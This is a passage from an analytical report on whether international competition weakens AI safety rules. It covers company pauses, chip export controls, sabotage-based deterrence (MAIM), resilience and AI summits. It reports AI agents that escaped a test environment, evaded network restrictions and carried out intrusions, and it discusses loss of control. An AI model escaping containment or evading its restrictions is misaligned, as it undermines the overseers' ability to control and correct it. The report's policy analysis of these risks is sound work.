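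The June order contains the clearest sign of competitive pressure. Its early-access period fell from 90 days to 30 after Trump objected that the draft could endanger the US lead over China. This fully meets the second condition but only partly meets the first, because the early-access period was new and the 90-day version never took effect.

Europe's main retreat concerns the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software for hiring or credit decisions. Most of these rules were due to apply from August 2026. According to the National Law Review, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July postponed them to December 2027, and moved the date for AI built into regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. The European Commission argued that the technical standards companies need in order to comply were late, and that Europe had to become more competitive. The late standards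 would have justified some delay even without American or Chinese rivals.

The postponement also has little to do with collective safety, because unfair hiring systems do mostly local harm. The rules for general-purpose models, which matter more to people abroad, became enforceable in August 2026 as planned.

France's earlier reversal on those same models is more revealing. France proposed bringing them under the AI Act, but about 18 months later, in late 2023, it joined Germany and Italy in arguing for voluntary self-regulation, so that European companies could compete in what the three governments called the global race of AI. Kraus links the change to the rise of the French company Mistral. Cédric O, a Mistral co-founder and former minister, warned that heavy compliance costs could kill the company. This looks like lobbying, which the third condition treats as a rival explanation to competition,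 but Mistral feared the costs partly because its American competitors were much richer. Competitive pressure often reaches governments through lobbying, and in such cases choosing one of the two as the cause is artificial.

The British case is harder to classify because Britain had no law to weaken. The government had promised binding rules for the most powerful models, but it kept postponing legislation while it published a plan for AI's economic opportunities, and its list of AI measures in September 2026 still contained no frontier AI bill. If Chatham House is right that ministers put American investment first, Britain is competing for capital rather than technological supremacy, and it might do so even if it had no fear of China.

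### Rules that became stricter

American states have meanwhile passed new laws. California requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, report critical safety incidents to the state, and give whistleblowers an anonymous channel. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million. New York's RAISE Act is almost identical and takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the German Marshall Fund, legislators in seven more states have introduced similar bills, with sponsors from both parties. Illinois has passed a law on AI therapists, which pose a more local risk.

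Opponents of state AI laws have cited competition with China, so far without much success. Supporters of a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation warned that the United States would otherwise lose the race. The House of Representatives passed the moratorium in 2025, but it never became law. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against state laws that conflict with federal policy, and set up a task force to challenge them in court. Many legal experts doubt that a president can override state laws without Congress, though the order may still discourage legislators from passing new ones.

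State legislators may be less receptive to the argument because national defence is not their responsibility. The California and New York laws were also easier to pass because complying takes developers little time. They require companies to write things down, follow their own plans and report failures. A stricter California bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down completely. The state laws show that competition has not prevented regulation, but they are much weaker evidence about rules that would slow a developer down.

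China is the most obvious example of a state that has kept its AI rules while racing. It has required prior approval of some AI services since 2023, when its companies were trying hard to catch up, and it has added rules since. But the requirement covers services that could sway public opinion, and a government that wants to control what chatbots tell its citizens may still be willing to take risks with powerful systems inside laboratories. China's rules show that a state in a race will keep the controls it values for its own reasons, and some of those controls also serve collective safety.

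### Companies that stopped anyway

OpenAI's training pauses in 2026 show that competition does not always prevail over caution. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported in August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. The pause in training models for release lasted two weeks, and the company's largest planned training run resumed on 28 August. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models again in September, after another agent evaded its network restrictions. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, OpenAI says the September pause was a real competitive setback.

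Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in late September that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to its most capable public model, because the system did not reliably stay within its limits in internal tests. The decision suggests that OpenAI did not put speed first, since it could have released the model with a warning.

Anthropic announced its own delay on the same day as OpenAI's November statement, moving the start of pretraining for its next model, the first and most expensive stage of building it, from November to January. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that the company had also paused the general release of new frontier models and would wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for AI research. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence*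 (2026), dozens of engineers had already moved from expanding the models' abilities to safety and compliance, and more than 100 other employees were following. Smaller experiments continue and will make up for part of the delay.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that no incident caused the delay and that the company will extend it if security is not good enough by January. Anthropic had been publicly listed for only 11 days, so its new shareholders had an obvious interest in speed. The company had weakened its written promise in February but held back voluntarily in November, so a company can evidently act more cautiously even after weakening its rules.

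Other motives make the pauses somewhat less impressive. OpenAI was short of computing power when it was considering a slowdown in September. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that heavy use of Astra had led the company to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 tier. A company that needs its chips to serve existing customers gives up less when it stops training. OpenAI also faced resignations, public warnings from former researchers and a growing risk of legal action.

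The pauses were short, too. Six weeks is a long time in a close race, but a difficult alignment problem might take years to solve. Each company also decided for itself when to resume. Both are at or near the front of the field, where the model by Roussel and colleagues predicts that restraint is easiest. A pause by a company that was falling behind would be better evidence that caution can withstand competition.

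### Asking others to slow down too

Staff and leaders of the AI companies have said they would rather slow down together than alone. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of 2026 asked for coordination, and some supporters of a slowdown gave stronger warnings. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Leo Gao of OpenAI, who compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. His colleague Alex Zhao warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks, as in the Manhattan Project.

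The same article describes two obstacles to a slowdown. About 40 per cent of the American stock market depends on expectations about AI, and a record third of the country's wealth is in shares, so a slowdown would be expensive for millions of people outside the AI industry. Laboratories and policymakers also fear that China would take the lead if America slowed down alone.

Anthropic has argued against acting alone in more detail. According to a Fudan University analysis of Anthropic's proposal for a pause in frontier development, the company wanted the leading laboratories to stop or slow down together and argued that a pause by one of them would achieve much less. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in September that he might coordinate a voluntary pause with rival laboratories, though Siddiqui thought agreement would be hard to reach. Later that month, OpenAI's *Building standards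 for the next phase of AI* called for compatible national and international standards and common rules for reporting incidents.

Amodei set out a plan in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He repeats it in the sequel, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*:

1. Companies admit independent evaluators who have nearly the same access as employees.
2. Democratic governments and the industry jointly govern the pace of AI.
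3. The United States seeks coordination with China on safety but keeps its export controls.

Anthropic has carried out the first step alone, but the second and third need other people's agreement. In November Amodei added principles for a federal law, including risk assessments before each training run, mandatory testing, limits on AI that improves itself and a regulator that could block a dangerous release. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic also plans its own policy on the speed of research.

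One would expect companies in a trust dilemma to make these appeals, but a company in a prisoner's dilemma might also make them, hoping to slow its rivals while it continued. Anthropic's delay and OpenAI's pauses make it more likely that the appeals were sincere, because insincere companies would have had no reason to slow themselves down.

Amodei wants to slow the race between American AI laboratories, and a federal law could end it, but he would not support a law so strict that the United States lost its lead over China. He considers a complete halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

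Amodei also argues that competition can raise standards, which he calls a "Race to the Top". Anthropic asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them. Amodei says that once a few recruits have done this, the other companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He offers no figures, but this is plausible because researchers are scarce and can choose their employer. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic has to race towards superintelligence to set an example, which encourages others to race too. He also thinks that even the best current practice is woefully inadequate, so persuading everyone to adopt it would not be worth a faster race.

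### What experts expect and what games suggest

Case studies can show why particular people loosened a rule, but not how dangerous the pressure is overall. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to estimate this. Over three rounds in late 2025, the experts rated 24 risks for the years up to 2030 using the Delphi method, in which participants rate anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers.

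Competitive dynamics tied with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks for the highest severity score, 3.49 out of 5. On average, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe from competition at 16.6 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 12.0 to 21.6) if organisations and governments took no additional measures. With pragmatic, cost-effective measures, the figure fell to about 7 per cent, one of the largest reductions in the study. The experts apparently think rules can reduce the risk from competitive pressure.

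A catastrophe in the study means more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage or comparable harm to society, so a severe financial loss would qualify without any deaths. The survey did not specify the pragmatic measures, so some experts may have imagined national laws and others a treaty. Risks that start high can also fall further. Saeri and colleagues describe the percentages as summaries of belief, not forecasts of proven accuracy.

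The study also cannot show that competition weakens safety, because its definition of competitive dynamics already assumes that racing makes unsafe releases more likely. It measures how seriously experts take that mechanism. Many of them mentioned race pressure when explaining their ratings of other severe risks. Saeri and colleagues conclude that voluntary action by developers will not be enough.

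*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues, draws on 43 sessions of *Intelligence Rising*, a game in which players represent governments and AI companies as AI advances. Over four years, the facilitators observed that races were destabilising. Players often negotiated international agreements, but these came under strain, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game.

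The paper reports patterns that facilitators noticed. It had no control group and no experiment that varied the strength of competition. The rules of the game also reflect its designers' beliefs about how AI will develop. Players risk nothing when they lose, which might make them more reckless than real officials. The sessions are useful mainly for showing that people who know the danger of racing, and can talk to their rivals, still find restraint hard to maintain.

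### Whether lighter rules buy security

Officials who loosen AI rules because of China assume that doing so makes their own country more secure. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this belief the "Regulation Sacrifice". He sets aside whether an arms race is under way and whether cooperation would be better, and argues that even a government that cares about nothing but national security should give up safety oversight for speed only if three assumptions hold.

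The first argument for speed is that it creates a lasting lead. Abiri replies that the performance gap between the best American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two per cent in 13 months. Permanently giving up safeguards to gain a few months is a poor trade. Still, a benchmark gap is an imperfect measure of strategic advantage, since countries with similar test scores can have very different numbers of chips. Supporters of speed could also argue that a country should not delay if it can lose its lead so easily.

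The second assumption is that rules slow innovation substantially. Against this, Abiri relies heavily on research into environmental policy, which has generally found small effects on competitiveness and some cases in which regulation encouraged cleaner technologies. He adds that clear rules reduce uncertainty for investors. The comparison with environmental policy fits reporting duties and liability rules better than it fits a ban on training a model until it is shown to be safe. Such a ban is meant to slow development, and more innovation elsewhere would not help a developer that had lost the race.

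The third assumption is that moving faster makes a country safer even if it gives up its safeguards. Abiri disputes this, citing dangers in the near, medium and long term. Without rules on security and the origin of content, hostile governments can use AI for disinformation and cyberattacks now. Without checks on models and on orders for synthetic DNA, small groups may later gain access to biological weapons. In the long run, unregulated competition may produce systems that nobody can control. In each case, a state's own deregulation makes it easier for dangerous capabilities to reach its enemies or escape human control.

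This last argument is the strongest of the three. A government worried about foreign attackers gains nothing from lax security at its own companies, because a stolen model directly helps its rival. Security rules, safe handling of pathogens and incident reporting therefore make sense even for a state that distrusts every other state. The argument is weaker for precautions that burden the state that takes them but benefit every country, such as delaying a powerful system for a year. Abiri shows that deregulation is often a mistake even for a selfish state, but such a state could agree with him and still take too few precautions.

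### Whether the rival is the careless one

People who argue for racing often also assume that the other side would build the same system with less care. If this were true, an American lead might reduce the danger even if racing increased it. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, has studied how China handles other dangerous technologies and describes his early findings in an interview with AI2050, a programme that funds AI research.

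Ding finds that China has a remarkable safety record in civil aviation and nuclear power, and often leads the world on common measures. When the US Federal Aviation Administration was helping India to improve aviation safety, it pointed to China as a model. This record is surprising because China is authoritarian and has developed very fast. Experts usually associate safe nuclear plants and chemical factories with a free press and strong democratic institutions, which make it harder to hide accidents. The worst civilian nuclear accident happened in the Soviet Union, at Chernobyl, and the Bhopal chemical disaster happened in India when it was industrialising quickly.

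Ding's interviews suggest how China managed this. In the United States, pilots and technicians report mistakes freely because the rules protect those who do. In China, people feared being punished for reporting mistakes, so the authorities increased the punishment for failing to report. Both countries ended up with rigorous reporting. International industry associations also helped. A crash damages the reputation of airlines everywhere, so companies had a reason to improve the weakest airlines, usually by privately comparing safety data and pressuring poor performers.

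The evidence shows that an authoritarian state can be careful with dangerous technology, but not that China is careful with AI. Aircraft crashes are public, frequent enough to learn from and bad for business, whereas an AI laboratory can hide a near-accident and nobody yet knows what an AI catastrophe would look like. China also entered civil aviation after other countries had worked out how to fly safely, and it was not trying to overtake a military rival by cutting safety checks. Ding presents the role of industry associations as an initial hypothesis, and the associations' secrecy makes it hard to test.

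Neither the United States nor China has a strong record on AI safety so far. Nearly all the agent intrusions described earlier involved American companies, but those companies disclosed many of them, and a Chinese developer might have kept similar incidents quiet. Ding notes that concern about AI safety is growing in China and that Chinese researchers are developing their own tests, including tests of whether a model can lie to its users. American officials who assume that China will take no precautions could therefore be racing against a more careful rival than they think, while Chinese officials have at least as much reason, after the summer's intrusions, to think that the Americans are careless.

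## Can a technological lead, deterrence or home defences replace international agreement?

A government that doesn't trust its rivals to be careful can try to protect itself without relying on their promises. It can stay far enough ahead to have time for precautions, threaten to sabotage a dangerous project abroad, or make its own hospitals, networks and power grids harder to damage. Each strategy has serious supporters, some of whom think it could work without a treaty.

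### A lead to spend on safety

A developer with a two-week lead can spend two weeks on testing without falling behind, and one with a two-year lead can stop to solve a hard problem and still finish first. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied this reasoning to countries in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He wrote that "every month of lead will matter for safety too", and that the greatest risks would come from a tight race in which both sides abandoned caution.

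Anthropic (2026) made a similar case in May, in *2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership*. The company hoped that democracies could gain a "commanding lead" by 2028 and so avoid a neck-and-neck race with the Chinese Communist Party. Jeffrey Ding, who studies China's safety record, objected in his newsletter ChinAI, where *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* compared the company's faith in its own assumptions to religious dogma.

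In June 2026 Bessent said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026). According to the Chinese news site Ifeng, he ranked this above worries about safety or unemployment.

Aschenbrenner valued a technological lead partly because it would give developers time to be careful, whereas Bessent treats the lead itself as the protection. In November he called it the best defence against Chinese models. If developers don't use the lead to take more care, it may still deter or outmatch a foreign attacker, but it does nothing to prevent accidents in American laboratories.

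### How far ahead the United States is

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many tests into one index of AI capability. Every model that led the index between 2023 and the end of 2025 came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months.

Epoch AI also found that open-weight models were four months behind the best closed ones on average from January to May 2026. The strongest open-weight models were Chinese, so China's lag was presumably short in that period too.

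The gap seems to have widened since. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, from late November, cites an Epoch estimate that GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu, is six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. It also gives a projection that the gap could reach nine months as American companies make their models harder to copy and Chinese companies lose access to chips.

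Other sources describe the US and China as nearly level. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) reports that Stanford University's AI Index put the gap between their top models at 2.7 per cent. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state newspaper China Daily, put it at about 3 per cent in October.

A small difference in scores can represent a lot of work, however. The open-weight models in Epoch's comparison trailed by 8 points, or about 5 per cent of the leading score. OpenAI took more than eight months to gain that much, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Yet Epoch converts the same gap to four months, so the conversion depends on the choice of models.

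Public releases may also understate the American lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, a newsletter article from December 2026, points out that OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out. The writer's personal estimate is that this adds about two months to the American lead. The delay gives American companies time to test for safety, but models can do damage before they are released, as some of the agents in the summer's intrusions did.

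### How chip controls protect the lead

Computing power explains much of the lead. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as their Chinese counterparts. On past trends, that should put them about 13 months ahead. The institute calculates that Chinese companies make up about half of this lead through distillation, which leaves a gap close to the one Epoch measures.

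Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and the tools for making them the most significant factor that policy could control in closing the gap. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, has restricted China's access to such chips since October 2022. In January 2025, shortly before Joe Biden left office, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and the parameters of some AI models. Four months later the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

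Trump has since made an exception for the H200, Nvidia's second-tier AI chip. According to The Straits Times, it is the most advanced chip that Chinese customers can buy under licence. Mint reports that Bessent expects no change in export policy on Nvidia, even after the scandal over the company's former chief executive and a suspected Chinese agent.

Chinese companies could still use better chips by renting computing power in other countries. The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop this. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold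 for a large amount is the maximum power of about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

Operators cannot avoid the limit by splitting a Chinese customer's work across linked data centres. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule also covers chips already installed abroad if their owner later rents them to Chinese customers. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS fears that buyers there will pass them on. It exempts some shipments to American companies.

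The same rule formally abolished the AI Diffusion Rule, including its export category for model parameters. The United States now controls the hardware used to make models more tightly than the models themselves, although a stolen or published model can harm people abroad without further US chip exports.

Enforcement will be difficult. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* reports that some of Nvidia's advanced chips recently turned up in a data centre used by China Telecom. The rule may also face a legal challenge. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS used to advise that selling computing power as a service fell outside the export regulations, and had asked Congress to extend its authority. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written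 the new rule, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement within the government.

There are early hints that the rule matters. Tom's Hardware cites reports that Zhipu has delayed releases for lack of chips and that Asian data centres have spare capacity. But DeepSeek is moving to chips from the Chinese company Huawei, and after only a few weeks it is too early to tell whether the controls will slow Chinese AI or only change its suppliers.

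### Would a lead of months be enough?

According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, put the lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". Amodei instead treats the lead as time that democracies can use to slow down, but warns that Chinese projects will overtake them if they slow down by more than that.

How long the budget lasts depends on how fast Chinese developers progress in the meantime. The table assumes a seven-month lead and compares two scenarios. In the first, Chinese developers continue at full speed whatever the Americans do. In the second, half of their progress depends on American progress, which roughly matches ChinaTalk's estimate that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow the United States so closely.

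| American pace | Time until China draws level, if its pace does not change | Time until China draws level, if half its progress depends on America's |
|---|---|---|
| Three-quarters of normal | 28 months | 56 months |
| Half of normal | 14 months | 28 months |
| Complete stop | 7 months | 14 months |

The last column is probably too optimistic, because Chinese developers could keep learning from American models already on sale until they caught up with them. It also depends on how much they gain by copying. Anthropic says its new protections have cut the data available to copiers by 90 to 99 per cent, but it expects copiers to find ways around them. ChinaTalk notes that customers can see a coding agent's actions even when its reasoning is hidden, so a rival can still train on those actions.

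ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could regulate its AI companies without an agreement with China and probably keep its lead. Each further step in capability needs several times as much computing power as the last, so companies that gave up a large share of their chips would lose less ground than one might expect. Delaying public releases might not shrink the lead at all, because if American companies held back new models for six more months, Chinese companies would have nothing new to learn from for about six months. However, capabilities inside the laboratories would keep growing, so a delay would mainly protect people from dangers that begin with a model's release.

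If ChinaTalk is right, a leading country gives up much less by taking precautions than the race models assume, which makes a strong case for national regulation. But the estimate of how much distillation contributes rests on little evidence, much of it from experiments with one DeepSeek model. In *“How many months are Chinese models behind” is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that the gap that matters is the one that would remain if the United States slowed down, not today's gap. Estimating that gap requires separating what China can do with its own chips, talent and data from what it gets through smuggling, copying, spying and buying American training material.

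Even a large lead helps safety only if the leader is willing to use it to slow down. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough. Nobody had a clear answer, and she concludes from their policies that they want the lead to be as large as possible. She finds that when the gap between models looks comfortable, officials and commentators keep citing other Chinese advantages. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but electricity cannot replace the advanced chips China lacks. Qian fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against slowing down.

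The American record so far supports her. The lead is at least six months, and the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic, like the government's early-access period, use only weeks of it. Trump cited the lead as a reason to shorten the early-access period, which is the opposite of what Aschenbrenner's argument implies.

The American lead over China is hard to use for safety partly because no single company holds it. On the index of the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 points in late November and the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Tom's Hardware notes that nearly all the leading Western laboratories scored between the two. If Anthropic stopped development for six months, American competitors would overtake it long before Moonshot did. To use the lead for safety, the government would have to slow all of these companies at once, as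 Amodei proposes.

Seven months might also be too short. That is enough time to run thorough tests or repair a security system, but nobody knows how long it would take to learn to control a system far more capable than people. A state that used up its whole lead without solving the problem would be competing with its rivals on equal terms again.

### Do controls make rivals less willing to cooperate?

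A country that restricts a rival's chips and then asks for joint restraint is asking the rival to accept second place. Bessent disagrees, saying that China talks about AI because the United States is ahead. The events of November are consistent with his view. BIS released its rule on 16 November, and Trump and Xi still reached an understanding on human control of military AI later that week, so export controls evidently do not rule out talks.

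However, China gives up little by exchanging warnings or making a promise about weapons. A joint slowdown would deprive it of the chance to catch up, so Beijing could reasonably ask for chips in return. If Washington refused, the controls would obstruct the agreement that matters most, and they would lose their value in negotiations once China could make its own advanced chips.

A very large lead raises a different problem. As Katzke and Futerman warn, rivals may attack before the leader's project is finished.

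### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, build a whole theory of stability on that reaction. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then headed the data company Scale AI. They call their theory Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side dares to attack because the other could still destroy it. It works like this:

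1. A state starts a project that could give it superintelligence and lasting dominance, perhaps by letting AI systems carry out AI research without people.
2. Its rivals see a threat to their survival whether the project succeeds or fails. If the state keeps control of the system, it can dominate them, and if it loses control, everyone is in danger.
3. The rivals prepare to disable the project before it is finished.
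4. The state cannot protect the project well enough to stop them.
5. Because it expects sabotage, the state does not try for dominance in the first place.

The rivals can choose from increasingly aggressive measures. They would start with espionage, such as reading a laboratory's internal messages. Next comes covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers tamper with training data, damage a model's parameters or make chips fail more often. Because training runs are unpredictable, the victim might blame bad luck. After that come open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants, then physical attacks on data centres, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI.

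Building data centres underground would not help much. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that a buried data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, cost several hundred billion dollars in total and remain vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff. They therefore believe that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) already describes relations between the AI powers.

They reject a Manhattan Project for superintelligence, which an advisory commission to the US Congress has proposed, because satellites could see it and it would be an obvious target. They also expect a voluntary moratorium to fail, because armed forces want the abilities that would trigger it and each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret.

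### What the threat of sabotage needs

Rivals can deter only what they can detect. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) is a research agenda for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that warns of extinction from AI. It accepts that AI projects are probably visible enough for deterrence for now but warns that this could change. A project's purpose is harder to see than its buildings. Even OpenAI needed days to trace the Hugging Face break-in to its own models, and foreign spies would have to recognise a far subtler change inside someone else's laboratory.

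States would also have to agree on what counts as a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues want them to distinguish destabilising projects from data centres that only run consumer services, and suggest inspections to tell the two apart. Automated AI research is the most likely trigger for a strike, but it is advancing gradually. Even Anthropic has had trouble ruling out that its own models had crossed its internal threshold for this capability. A rival with less information might strike too early or too late.

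The threat must be serious enough to change a state's decision. A nuclear attacker risks its own destruction, whereas a state that tries for superintelligence and fails may lose only the project. Suppose a state values dominance at 10, a sabotaged project at −1 and not trying at 0, and ignores the danger of losing control. It should try if it thinks its chance of escaping sabotage is greater than one in 11. Rivals can strengthen the deterrent by threatening other targets, as the top of the escalation ladder allows, but they then risk a wider war.

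Deterrence also requires laboratory security to fall within a narrow range. Barnett and Scher point out that laboratories would need enough protection to keep terrorists from stealing models but not enough to keep out foreign intelligence services. A company that improved its security for good reasons could therefore weaken deterrence. Hendrycks and colleagues draw a parallel with the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each would remain vulnerable.

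To keep sabotage from growing into war, Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states explain the escalation ladder to one another in advance, develop better cyberattacks so that they don't need missiles, and build large data centres far from cities. They also propose keeping advanced chips from rogue states, which might not respond predictably to threats. Barnett and Scher still rate the risk of war under this strategy as high, although they expect less misuse than today and a medium risk of losing control. They consider current thinking about the strategy underdeveloped, and their ratings are judgements rather than measurements.

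Hendrycks and colleagues answer partly that the standoff is temporary. A state that wants the benefits of more capable AI would have a reason to accept inspections, since openness would protect its data centres from attack. They suggest joint off-switches and AI systems that could inspect a site without revealing its secrets. But inspections, shared thresholds and promises not to fortify data centres are what an arms-control agreement would consist of. Sabotage might frighten states into such an agreement, but without one, deterrence would depend on guesswork. Deterrence also does nothing to prevent accidents in projects too small to alarm anyone.

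### Stronger defences at home

Resilience means limiting the harm that AI does and recovering from it quickly. A country can build resilience without a rival's consent and without judging the rival's intentions. Resilience works wherever an attack comes from, so the country does not need to know whether a foreign criminal used an American or a Chinese model.

*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), a RAND paper, draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents". Perrow argued that small failures in a complex system can combine in ways nobody foresaw. If the parts also depend closely on one another, there is little time to intervene, so some accidents will happen despite good safety devices. Jackson expects the same of AI agents working inside power grids, companies and government offices. He cites a 2026 survey by the consultancy Deloitte in which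 almost a quarter of companies already using AI made at least moderate use of agents, while only one in five had mature rules for governing them.

Jackson argues that resilience can also help a country win, because what matters is the benefit left after losses from accidents and misuse. Suppose one country gains 100 units a year from advanced AI but loses 40 to incidents, while another starts two years later and loses only 15. The second country nets 85 a year against the first country's 60, and overtakes it in total just under seven years after the first country started. So even a government that cares only about competition has a reason to invest in safety. The argument assumes, though, that the leader doesn't use its two years to shut the other country out, and that no single incident is catastrophic. Jackson concentrates on futures between abundance and extinction.

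In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor also make resilience central to policy. They doubt that governments can stop AI capabilities from spreading, and they worry that concentrating models in a few hands creates single points of failure. They prefer to put defences where attacks arrive. An email provider can block a fraudulent message whichever model wrote it, and a software company can use AI to find and repair weaknesses before criminals exploit them.

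Hendrycks and colleagues agree that frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser, can become quite safe. But power and water systems often run for years with known weaknesses, because operators cannot interrupt them or the original supplier has gone out of business. Some damaged transformers take years to replace. Defenders also have to find every weakness, because an attacker needs only one. Defences were uneven in the 2026 incidents, in which Hugging Face stopped its intruders but the Medicare breach went unnoticed.

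Biological defence is harder still. A pathogen spreads by itself while scientists develop a vaccine, and many viral diseases have no cure. Barnett and Scher therefore doubt that heavy investment in defensive technology can make up for the wide release of very capable models. Better ventilation, early detection of outbreaks and checks on synthetic DNA orders could reduce the danger, but a country that takes these measures would still suffer if a pandemic began in one that did not.

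Resilience also offers little protection against a permanent loss of control. Monitoring and disconnecting machines might stop a runaway system with modest capabilities, but one far more capable than its human opponents could probably get around defences designed to stop hackers.

Home defences, such as better protection for hospitals, are unlikely to frighten other states, which gives them an advantage over a technological lead and the threat of sabotage. If defences limited what the winner of an AI race could do to the loser, they would also make winning less valuable. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, that makes states more willing to pause.

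The table compares the three strategies as they would work without an international agreement.

| Danger | Technological lead | Threat of sabotage | Home defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse by criminals or terrorists | Delays their access to the strongest abilities by some months, until open-weight models catch up | Hardly helps, because they need no large project of their own | Help most against cyberattacks, less against engineered pathogens |
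| Attack by a rival state | Helps while it lasts, but a very large lead may provoke an attack | May deter a bid for dominance, at the risk of escalation; does little against attacks with existing models | Limit the damage, but leave critical infrastructure partly exposed |
| Loss of control | Helps only if the leader spends it on safety, and does not make a rival's system safe | May delay the largest projects if rivals notice in time; misses smaller ones | Help to detect and contain a modest system; little use against a far more capable one |

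## What have the summits, safety institutes and United Nations bodies achieved?

Alongside their national strategies, governments have tried since 2023 to deal with AI together through summits, a network of testing institutes, a European treaty and several United Nations (UN) bodies. These efforts can be judged by who took part, what they promised, whether the promises are binding, and whether anyone changed their conduct because of them. The last is the hardest to establish, because a company that publishes a safety plan after a summit might have published it anyway.

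### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

The British government called the first summit, held at Bletchley Park, the AI Safety Summit. Later hosts dropped "safety" from the name. France held an AI Action Summit and India an AI Impact Summit.

| Summit | Who endorsed the main text | Who held back | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU | No government that attended | Severe risks from frontier AI |
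| Seoul, May 2024 | Ten countries and the EU at leaders' level; 27 countries and the EU at ministers' level | China, which attended the ministers' session | Safety, innovation and inclusion |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China and India, and the EU | The United States and the United Kingdom | Inclusive and sustainable AI |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 88 countries and international organisations, including the United States, the United Kingdom and China | No leading AI power | Access to AI and its use for development |

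None of these texts is binding. In the Bletchley Declaration, governments acknowledged that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and promised to study the risks together and develop policies at home. These promises were modest, but the declaration is the only one of the four texts centred on catastrophic risk that both the United States and China endorsed.

In Seoul, ministers set themselves the harder task of identifying thresholds beyond which a model would pose severe risks without safeguards, such as by helping terrorists obtain biological weapons or by evading human oversight. They aimed to have proposals ready for the Paris summit, but governments did not agree on any thresholds there. The French hosts had made safety part of one of the summit's five themes, which also included work, culture and public-interest AI.

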